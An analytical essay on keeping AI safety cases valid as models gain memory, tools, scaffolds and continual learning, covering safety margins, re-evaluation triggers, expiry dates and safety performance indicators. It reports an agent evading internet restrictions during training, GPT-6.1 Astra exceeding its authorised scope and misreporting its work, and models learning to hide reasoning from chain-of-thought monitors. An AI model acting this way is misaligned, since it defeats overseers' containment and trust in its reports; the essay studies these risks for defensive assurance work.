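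Agents can also save tools they have written. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, Astra built a route-finding program for a maze game, then wrote others to handle combat and moving guards. A tool like this may be safe for the task it was written for but unsafe for the next one. In one of Shao and colleagues' 25 tests, an agent first has to extract files from an archive and may write a tool to do it. In the second task, it gets an archive that could contain a malicious path leading outside the intended folder, and its tool may not check for that. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the tests' second tasks.

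The order of an agent's steps can also change. Shao and colleagues used software that automatically revises an agent's workflow to improve its programming scores. After 20 rounds, the workflow generated three answers and combined them. With this seemingly harmless change, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate for those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the request was for malware.

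These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist some of the effects. Even if the effects were less common, they would still complicate a safety case, because each agent accumulates a different history. Two hospitals can start with the same version of a model, the same tools and an empty memory, and a month later their agents can behave differently, so a test of one agent is weak evidence about the other.

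One advantage of memory over fine-tuning is that people can read and delete saved notes. If an agent goes wrong, its operator can clear the memory and return to the configuration the developer tested, unless the agent has also changed its tools or other files.

### Learning that changes the weights

Continual learning changes the weights themselves after deployment. This lets a model adapt to conditions missing from its original training data. One danger is catastrophic forgetting. A stop-sign detector that keeps learning through a foggy winter may get worse at recognising signs in bright sunlight, and nobody will find out until summer unless they keep testing it on sunny images.

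Another danger is that a system has to guess the labels for the data it collects in use, because nobody supplies them. Suppose the detector labels 1,000 new images and gets 90% right. If it trains on all of them, it learns from 100 wrong labels. It could train only on the labels it is confident about, but then it would learn least from unfamiliar images, which are the ones it most needs, and it would still learn from any confident mistakes.

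The effects of safety training can also weaken. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on programming problems they had generated. In the two models they followed over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent. They observed such losses even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

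Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tried to build a computer-vision system that could learn safely in use. They work for the US Navy and wanted the system to track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Their design has several small image classifiers and a manager that combines their answers, giving more weight to those that seem trustworthy on the current image. Other components detect unfamiliar images, check the system against its requirements, and retrain the classifiers. The checks include a stored test set to detect forgetting.

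Each classifier has a reserved set of weights and a second set that keeps learning. The learning set replaces the reserved one only under three conditions:

1. A human supervisor approves the change, unless the operator has switched off this requirement.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or the new ones perform better and the operator has chosen to maximise performance.

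With this arrangement, learning and deployment are separate steps, and the system has to pass a test between them. The second condition is the hard one to check, because the system has no correct labels for live images and so can't measure its accuracy on them. It uses its own confidence as a substitute. Confidence and accuracy were correlated in the experiments, but the system could still be confident when it is wrong.

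Goodman and colleagues tested the design on rotated handwritten digits, a much easier problem than a carrier deck. A classifier that had learned from digits rotated by up to 10 degrees got every digit right between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22% between 90 and 120. In another experiment, the classifiers started with rotations of up to 20 degrees, and the incoming digits were rotated further over time. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range when the data changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. It is unclear how slow the change must be, since the paper gives 10 degrees per step for the fast test and 5 to 20 for the slow one, and it averaged only three runs of each.

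The design also includes a predictor, which simulates data the system is likely to encounter, and a certifier, which uses those simulations to estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements. A safety case would depend heavily on these two components, but Goodman and colleagues left experiments on them to future work.

Continual learning can also invalidate the written argument that a system is safe. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, think it makes sense to update this argument at well-defined points between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people. During a mission, software would instead keep recalculating the probability that the system has a stated property. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within two metres of the centreline as it taxis. Its network was trained offline, so the example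 demonstrates the calculation but does not test continual learning.

### Whether frontier models learn while people use them

Frontier developers do not appear to update a model's weights continuously while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes developers collecting feedback, fine-tuning a new version and testing it before releasing it. In early 2026, Lawfare reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* also describes the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen. It calls this fortunate for now, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the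 second we deploy them?*, which was online in September 2026, still says that learning "largely stops" at deployment.

These accounts cannot rule out systems that developers have not announced, and the Oxford article says there is little transparency about how often developers update their models. But on the public evidence, the frozen-model assumption is still roughly correct for a frontier model's weights between updates.

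Specialised models can change much faster. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day, according to Lawfare. If each update is released as a separate version, a developer can in principle test every one, but it has only a few hours to do so and will probably have to automate the testing.

Small errors in that test add up. Suppose that 1 new version in 100 is unsafe, and the test misses 1 unsafe version in 20. Each update then has a 0.05% chance of putting an unsafe version into use, which might be acceptable once a year. With four updates a day, the chance of at least one unsafe version in a year is

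1 − 0.9995<sup>1,460</sup> ≈ 0.52.

A test that is good enough for occasional updates may be far too weak for frequent ones, even if it is just as accurate each time.

### What the safety case has to describe

When only the tools, scaffold or safeguards change, the safety case has to describe a configuration that includes the exact weights, the prompts, the tools, the effort setting, what the model can remember during a task, and who has access. If customers can choose some of these, it has to cover the range of choices they can make. A result from the Standard harness can't support a claim about what Astra will do in every product.

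If an agent has memory, a description of its configuration goes out of date whenever it saves a note. The safety case still needs to identify the weights and the starting configuration, but it also needs rules for what the agent may save, how long it keeps each note and which tasks may retrieve it. For example, a medical office could make its software retrieve a patient's notes only when the request concerns that patient. If the software enforces this rule, the agent can't use one patient's notes for a request about another, however many notes it has saved. The office would need a separate rule for outdated notes, because the agent could still retrieve an outdated note about the right patient.

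The safety case for a system that learns continually has to describe the starting weights and the rule for changing them, including which data the system may learn from and which checks a new version must pass before use. It also has to give reasons to expect that the rule will keep producing safe versions. The three conditions in Goodman and colleagues' design are a rule of this kind, but the rule is only as reliable as the test in the second condition. Keeping the weights inside a certified region would be a stronger rule, if the system is small enough that someone can certify one.

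## How frontier safety cases limit the period and conditions of their validity

Developers cannot test a model before release with every scaffold, tool and saved note it will be used with, but they can limit what they claim. They can state the conditions the safety case covers, leave a margin between the capability they measured and the level they consider dangerous, name the changes that will trigger new tests, and set an expiry date. The published templates for frontier safety cases combine these measures in different ways.

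### What the templates hold fixed

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines the first three. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm even without safeguards, and a control argument is that it can't with the existing safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will reliably behave well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

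Different changes undermine each kind of safety argument. An inability argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so removing one doesn't weaken it, but a better scaffold might. A control argument can survive a gain in capability if the safeguards still hold. A trustworthiness argument depends on how the model tends to behave, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its behavior without teaching it anything very dangerous. A deference argument relies on an AI adviser's judgment, so an update to the adviser can undermine it even if the system it assessed stays the same.

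Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, whose main claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer identifies the easiest routes to serious harm, such as a technically minded person with no security training using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The results must show that the model can't raise the untrained person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

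| Step in the argument | What has to stay true | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the easiest routes to harm | Attackers have no easier route | A kind of attack that nobody foresaw |
| Poor results on the exercises mean little help with real attacks | The exercises and pass marks reflect what real attackers need | Skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together |
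| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Nobody finds much better prompts, tools or training data | A new scaffold, or a government's private collection of software flaws |
| The developer will catch new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring and the emergency response are fast enough | Harm that spreads within hours, or comes from copies the developer can't see |

The template leaves the developer to fill in the deployment context, including whether it will publish the weights and whether it will release the model in stages. The developer also supplies a revision protocol, which explains how it will update the safety case if circumstances change, and an emergency protocol, which explains how it will take the model offline. No step in the argument has an expiry date, so the safety case stands until new information casts doubt on it.

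Buhl and colleagues come closer to using all four devices. They want the scope to state which changes the safety case already covers, which would require an update, and how long the case is valid (two years, for example). Their sketch for an imaginary trillion-parameter model also includes a margin for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training using 10% of the pretraining computation. If later gains exceed this margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

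The same sketch defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was lower would take about 30 million years without such an event. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. It comes mostly from tests of what the model can do, and it is valid only as long as the link between those tests and real harm holds. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably.

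Buhl and colleagues chose their figures to illustrate the format, not to recommend them. They say research is still needed on when and how to update a safety case after release, and suggest looking at how the software and autonomous-vehicle industries do it. The FDA's change plans are one approach from another industry, but they depend on a narrow intended use.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case in older industries as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. The frontier templates focus on one decision, whether to deploy, so the scope, margin, triggers and expiry date must replace that continuing maintenance.

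### Scope statements

A scope statement narrows "this model is safe" to something like "this model is safe through our API, with these safeguards, for users with these tools". If the developer publishes the weights, the claim no longer applies, regardless of whether the old tests were good enough.

Limiting a safety case to certain conditions of use makes its claim easier to support, but the developer then needs people to use the model under those conditions. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use a developer might exclude, and add that the safety case may have to explain how the developer will prevent it. A line in the terms of service won't stop a worried user from describing a lump and asking what it is. If the safety case leaves out all such conversations, its conclusion may be correct but apply to little of the model's actual use.

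A developer that runs the model itself can enforce some conditions, for example by vetting users or limiting which tools they can connect. It can't do this once it publishes the weights, so Goemans and colleagues think the safety case for an open model needs more foresight. In practice, the safety case has to cover the modified versions other people are likely to make. OpenAI tried to cover some of these by fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology and hacking before publishing the weights.

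Vaguely worded conditions also weaken a safety case. If a safety case for GPT-4o had covered "minor updates to tone and helpfulness", OpenAI could reasonably have included the April 2025 update, because it expected the effects to be subtle. The sycophantic version would then have reached users without a new safety case. A better condition would name something the developer can check, such as how often the new version endorses a bad plan in a fixed set of conversations. That condition would have helped only if somebody had thought of sycophancy beforehand.

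Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a safety case's scope wide, since they can't sell excluded uses with the same assurance. Buhl and colleagues think a wide scope benefits society too, as far as developers can justify it, but expect that safety cases for more capable models may have to cover particular applications instead of general release.

### Safety margins

Let *m* be the capability that testers measured, *L* the level at which the developer considers the model dangerous, and *G* the factor by which the model's real capability exceeds the measurement. An inability argument holds as long as

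*m* × *G* < *L*.

The margin is *L*/*m*, the largest gain for which the argument still holds. The gain *G* may come from ability that the testers missed and from ways that users later find to get more out of the model.

Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to allow for attackers who keep an improved scaffold to themselves and for governments that have better fine-tuning data than the testers had. Both use up part of the same safety margin. If the danger level is three times the measured capability, the model stays below it even if the developer missed half of the model's ability, or if a scaffold later doubles it. If both happen and the gains multiply, the model's capability is four times what was measured, which is above the danger level.

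In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to OpenAI's original policy for managing severe risks, thezvi argued that no tester, however skilled, can bring out every ability that internet users will after a model's release. Thresholds therefore have to allow for abilities the developer has not been able to demonstrate.

The developer needs to forecast *G* to decide how large the margin should be. Buhl and colleagues suggest extrapolating from past trends, which works only if future gains resemble past ones.

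METR's time horizon is one measure with a clear trend. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that a developer tests a model, finds a horizon of two hours, and puts the danger level at six hours. It plans to review the safety case after six months. If horizons double every four months, they grow over that interval by a factor of

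2<sup>6/4</sup> ≈ 2.8,

which takes two hours to about 5.7 and stays just below the limit. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. At that rate, the factor is

2<sup>182.5/89</sup> ≈ 4.1,

which gives about 8.3 hours, well over the limit. The threefold margin would last a little over six months at the slower rate, but only 141 days at the faster one. A review every six months could be just in time or six weeks late, depending on which estimate is right.

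These trends compare successive models, however, and don't measure how much one model gains after its release. The calculation shows how far ahead a new model might be of the one the developer tested six months earlier, which helps in deciding how often to test new models. It is a poor guide to the margin for a model already in use. If nobody finds a better way to use that model, its horizon will still be two hours at the end of the year.

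A single model can also improve much faster than the trend, as GPT-6 Astra did when a new harness raised its low-effort score on ARC-AGI-3 from 17.5% to 98.0%. To estimate gains within one model, a developer would have to keep retesting its older models with the newest scaffolds and compare the results with those at launch.

Training computation is an even less reliable way to measure a margin. A customer could change the imaginary model a great deal by fine-tuning it on insecure code, which would use less than two millionths of its 10% allowance.

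Margins also work only for arguments about quantities. A developer can leave a gap between a two-hour horizon and a six-hour limit. An equivalent margin is much less clear for the claim that a model won't deceive its users, since one round of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects the training data never mentioned.

### Re-evaluation triggers

Buhl and colleagues suggest updating a safety case at regular intervals, in response to particular events, or both. Their examples of events are a significant enhancement to the model after release and a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). A developer that relies on events is assuming that a dangerous change will show up in what it monitors, early enough to act on.

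How early a developer must respond to a growing risk depends on how quickly it can act. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a reaction time of one month. According to a footnote, this figure is an arbitrary placeholder for the developer's conservative estimate of how long it would need to notice a growing risk and reduce it before it crosses the threshold.

Suppose the risk from misuse doubles every three months, which means it grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.26, each month. If responding to an alarm takes one month, the alarm has to go off when the risk reaches 79% of the limit, or 50% if responding takes three months. This works only when the risk grows gradually. No warning level would have caught the customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds, because its behaviour changed suddenly.

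A new jailbreak triggers a response only after the safeguard has already failed, so the safeguard stays broken during the month of reaction time. A developer can prepare for this by assuming from the start that somebody will find a jailbreak, and arguing in the safety case that the harm done in one month would still be acceptable.

The safety case from a system's launch is still useful when a trigger is met. UK AISI describes how a response team might use it to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. Suppose the case relied on a filter blocking 99% of dangerous requests, and a new jailbreak reduces this to 80%. The share that gets through has risen twentyfold, and the team can look up which claims depended on the original figure. If the developer had recorded only that the filter was "effective", the team would have to reassess the safeguards from scratch.

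### Expiry dates

Triggers fail if nobody notices the change. An expiry date works even then, because the safety case lapses on a fixed day whether or not anything seems wrong. However, the developer still assumes that nothing important will change before that day.

Buhl and colleagues mention a safety case that is valid for two years and, separately, a margin for one year of better scaffolding and prompting. A developer that copied both into one safety case would expect the margin to run out a year before the case expired. To be consistent, the case should end when it reaches its expiry date, the margin runs out, or an event triggers a new assessment, whichever comes first.

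An expiry date also has to have consequences. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it or restrict what it does, but Goemans and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to avoid such extreme responses. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep using the model after its safety case lapses. The safety case would therefore have to cover the whole time that people might use the weights, and nobody knows how long that is.

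A useful renewal of a safety case would repeat the tests with current tools and check whether attackers have learned anything new. Putting a new date on the old evidence is easiest, but it defeats the purpose if the concern was that scaffolds had improved, since the old tests used the old scaffolds. Retesting takes time. If a renewal takes two months and lasts for six, the team spends a third of its year on one model, and a developer that releases a new model every few weeks will soon have several to renew. The developer may prefer to retire old models, which is safer for it but leaves customers who had pinned those versions looking for a replacement.

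### How developers' rules have changed

Frontier developers use company-wide safety policies to decide when to test their models, and they write safety cases or system cards for particular models under those policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The specific conditions that prompt a new test have changed a good deal.

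Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests involved fine-tuning the model to bring out those capabilities, then measuring the model with and without its safeguards.

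*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* compared this interval favourably with the wider one in Anthropic's policy at the time. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that another ability could therefore conceivably change the risk over a threefold increase or less.

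Testing at every doubling of training compute is more likely to catch an emerging ability than testing at every fourfold increase. If an ability emerges over a threefold increase, testing at every doubling guarantees at least one test while it is developing. With tests at every fourfold increase, the ability can go from absent to complete between two tests. But no interval based on training compute triggers a new test when a customer adds a scaffold or an agent fills its memory, and fine-tuning that uses little compute rarely triggers one.

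OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to a system's level of capability. A system that reaches High capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. One that reaches Critical capability, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Such a rule matches the risk better because it applies however the model got its ability. The developer still needs to know when to measure, though, and a model can reach a higher level between measurements.

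Google DeepMind's policy used alert thresholds in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a rule that when a model reaches a threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. The rule specifies who must act, but it relies on tests to detect that the model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports have an advantage over testing each release once, because Anthropic also reconsiders models it has already released. New information about old tests can then lower a rating, as it did in August 2026, even if no model has changed. The disadvantage is that new models keep arriving between reports.

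In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for assessing the risk that a model gets round its oversight mechanisms. Staff can therefore use a model heavily before most of the newer framework applies to it.

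Internal use can reveal problems that scheduled tests miss. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, and the model's persistence gave it more chances to do things they didn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Unexpected failures prompted this response, which was possible because few people had the model.

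By the end of November, OpenAI was proposing thresholds for the whole industry. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building systems above each threshold, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities that the model gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

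perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better prediction lowers it. Perplexity has some advantages over compute as a trigger, because it measures the result of training rather than the compute used, and a developer can calculate it for any checkpoint without simulating an attack.

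According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two serious limitations of perplexity. It is hard to compare between laboratories, and it does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

The first difficulty arises partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, whose natural logarithm is −3,000. If one model splits the passage into 1,500 tokens, its perplexity is e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. If the other splits it into 1,200, its perplexity is e<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 12.2, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Laboratories could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI published figures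 for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

The second limitation matters more for a safety case. GPT-6 Astra's weights would give the same perplexity on a fixed passage whatever harness they were later run in, so a limit on perplexity would not have distinguished the 17.5% system from the 98.0% one. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect any gains that come from outside the weights. OpenAI also does not specify in the proposal who would enforce the limits.

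### Safety cases for training runs

During training, there is no fixed model at all. The weights change at every step, so if a developer tests a checkpoint on Monday, the run has produced a different model by Tuesday. A safety case for a training run therefore can't be about one set of weights. It has to support a claim about every model that the run produces:

for every step *t*, the model with weights *w<sub>t</sub>* does no serious harm in the training environment.

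In September 2026, OpenAI proposed initial guidelines for safety cases that cover reinforcement learning, in which a frontier model may write code and use tools while it is still learning. The guidelines do not apply to later use of the model inside or outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, they cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

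The guidelines have three main parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. To do this, they should clean up the training tasks with AI agents and manual review, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if this exceeds a set limit. If a model can tell a test from ordinary work, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside it.

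Many developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI advises against letting automated graders see this reasoning. If training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to leave out the parts a monitor would flag and still do the same things. A clean result from the monitor would then be weaker evidence of safety than it was at the start of the run, even though the monitor's software had not changed.

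Developers should test containment by repeatedly attacking their own sandboxes, the closed environments where models train, and fix the gaps they find. They should monitor agents' actions live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. They should also store records where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can rely on them.

Most of this is a control argument, as Goemans and colleagues use the term. It suits a changing model because the sandbox and the pause mechanism can stay the same while the weights change. It replaces the assumption that the model is frozen with the assumption that the containment will hold against every model in the run, including ones that don't exist yet.

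Only days earlier, one of OpenAI's agents had slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in response. OpenAI's guidelines suggest using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox, after a safety analysis. This is a sensible way to keep the test up to date, but the attacking checkpoint is always older than the model the sandbox has to hold next. If OpenAI runs the attack every ten days, then for up to ten days it depends on the newer weights being no better at escaping, or on the sandbox being strong enough to hold them anyway. OpenAI therefore still needs a safety margin, and the size of that margin depends on how quickly hacking skill grows within one training run, which trends between released models don't measure.

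Smaller training runs provide another source of evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. A small run can expose faults in the sandbox and the training tasks with less compute. It is weaker evidence that the large run will stay safe, because a new ability may appear only at the larger scale. This was a specific concern for OpenAI, whose *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

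By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. It now considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. In deployment, where a model has wider access, the safety argument depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

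Moving from one stage to the next is a good trigger for a new safety argument because OpenAI decides when it happens and so can't fail to notice it. The move can also undermine the old argument. A model may have stayed off the internet during training because it behaved well or because it had no way to get online, and only the first reason still supports the argument once an employee connects the model to a browser. The developer needs other triggers within a stage, because a model in internal use can gain memory or new tools without moving to external deployment.

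In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement on current practice. The post also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope and was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI hopes to start further reinforcement-learning runs from the same base model. Each run will produce new weights, so the next candidate will need its own deception tests, and a safety case would have to explain what OpenAI changed in training to prevent the same result.

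## Monitoring whether a safety case still holds

Every safety case depends on predictions about what will happen after release, and a developer can check some of them against what happens. Re-evaluation triggers and the monitors in transfer assurance rely on these checks. The checks are useful only if someone has decided beforehand which observations would count against which claims.

The stop-sign detector's safety case, for example, assumes that fog rarely passes 0.5 on the engineers' artificial scale. To monitor this assumption, the engineers need a measurement, such as the share of driving time that the cars spend in thicker fog, and a threshold, say 1% in any month. They also need to record which claim depends on the assumption. If the share reaches 2% in a new region, they suspend the claim that the detector works in fog there, and keep the cars off foggy roads until they have new evidence.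 The claims about glare don't depend on fog, so the engineers don't need to revisit them.

### From dynamic safety cases to safety performance indicators

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed this kind of link in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). They connected the monitoring of a system in service to changes in its safety argument, using an example from aviation. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues credit them with the concept but say the early research didn't explain how to define the monitors, collect the data or respond to an alarm.

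UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, is more specific. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. How smoothly a car takes corners is a measure of comfort, and becomes a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. Similarly, if a camera misses 1% of objects, engineers still have to work out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for, and set the threshold accordingly.

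Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators measure warning signs, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the risk predicted from the leading indicators with the harm that followed, and correcting the indicators if the prediction was wrong.

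Two of the standard's provisions matter particularly for models that change. The manufacturer must record which configuration each measurement came from and consider whether a software update requires new indicators. A good record for version 7 of a detector therefore can't be carried over to version 8 unnoticed.

Under the UL 4600 definition, a breached threshold means that the claim is false, but a claim can also be false without any breach. Ratiu and colleagues give several reasons for this, including that a safety case may be too large for engineers to monitor every claim and that a threshold may not catch every way a claim can fail. They suggest checking the monitoring itself as well. One check would raise an alarm if an accident happened without any earlier warning from the indicators, and another would do so if new breaches arrived before the team had finished analysing the previous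 ones. They have not yet validated these checks.

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) presents a method for choosing what to monitor by taking the claims in the safety case and looking for ways each could be wrong. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

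### From a breached threshold to a change in risk

A breached threshold shows which claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connect the indicators to a model of the whole system's risk. They are particularly concerned with practical drift, in which operators relax one precaution after another to improve performance. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows, but the risk gradually rises above the level the regulator approved.

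Like Asaadi and colleagues, they use the example of an aircraft whose camera and neural network keep it on the runway's centreline as it taxis. If the markings are hard to see, the aircraft is supposed to stop relying on the network. This precaution worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. Later, to get aircraft off the runway faster, the operator lets the network stay in control for longer. By the original standard, the precaution then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai use Bayesian updating, which here means adding the new counts to the old ones:

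(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.714.

The new data also suggests that the markings are obscured about 6.7% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. With both changes, the estimated probability of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. This is still in the "low" risk category, but 1.49 times the approved baseline. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the probability reaches about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the baseline, and exceeds the approved limit. The calculation can reveal this before any aircraft has left the runway.

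Adding old and new counts together is misleading if the system has changed, as with the pooled detector results in CUBICS. The precaution worked only 60% of the time in service, but including the 32 tests from before the operator changed it raises the estimate to 71%.

Starting a new count avoids this, but small counts produce unreliable alarms. Denney and Pai set the alarm to sound if the precaution fails more than twice in 10 operations. If the precaution still worked exactly 75% of the time, the alarm would sound in about 47% of sets of 10 operations.

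### How much an alarm can tell

Suppose that a company sells an AI agent, and customers report about 10 incidents a week in which the agent exceeded its instructions. The company's safety case claims that the rate will stay at this level. If the reports are independent, the probability of exactly *k* reports in a week with an average of λ is

e<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. Adding up the probabilities for every count at or above the threshold gives the chance of an alarm.

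| Alarm sounds at | Weeks with a false alarm, at the normal rate of 10 | Weeks with an alarm, if the rate doubles to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 reports | 8.3% | 90% |
| 18 reports | 1.4% | 70% |
| 21 reports | 0.2% | 44% |

With the threshold at 18, the company gets a false alarm about once every 70 weeks and has a 91% chance of noticing a doubled rate within two weeks. It is much less likely to notice a gradual worsening. If the average rises only to 12, the alarm sounds in about 6% of weeks.

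Even if a monitor rarely raises a false alarm, most of the alarms it raises can be false. If the rate doubles in only one week in 100, about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. The company should therefore suspend the claim while it investigates, rather than conclude that the claim is false. It also has to allow for changes in use, because twice as many customers may send twice as many reports about an unchanged agent.

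The method is far less informative about a harm that has never occurred. By the rule of three, a year without an event rules out only rates above about three a year, at 95% confidence. If an update makes a once-in-a-century disaster ten times more likely, the disaster still has only about a 10% chance of happening in the following year. Otherwise, the monitor shows zero all year, as it did for the old version.

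Some rare failures happen often enough across a large fleet to be counted. Koopman and Kane consider a manufacturer that has allowed for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident in one car doesn't show that this allowance was wrong, so the manufacturer has to look at the whole fleet. If 10,000 cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, the manufacturer should expect 1.5 incidents a year, and several years of data would show whether there were too many. A chatbot with millions of users can provide similar data about everyday failures, but not about a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once.

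The developer can count warning signs instead, such as attempts by an agent to leave its sandbox, but then needs to know how many attempts correspond to one disaster. UL 4600 recommends comparing predicted harm with actual harm, which isn't possible here because no actual harm has occurred. The developer therefore has to base the threshold on a model of how the harm would happen.

### Estimating risk from tests of safeguards

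*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* presents such a model for an imaginary AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer's main claim is that, with the safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

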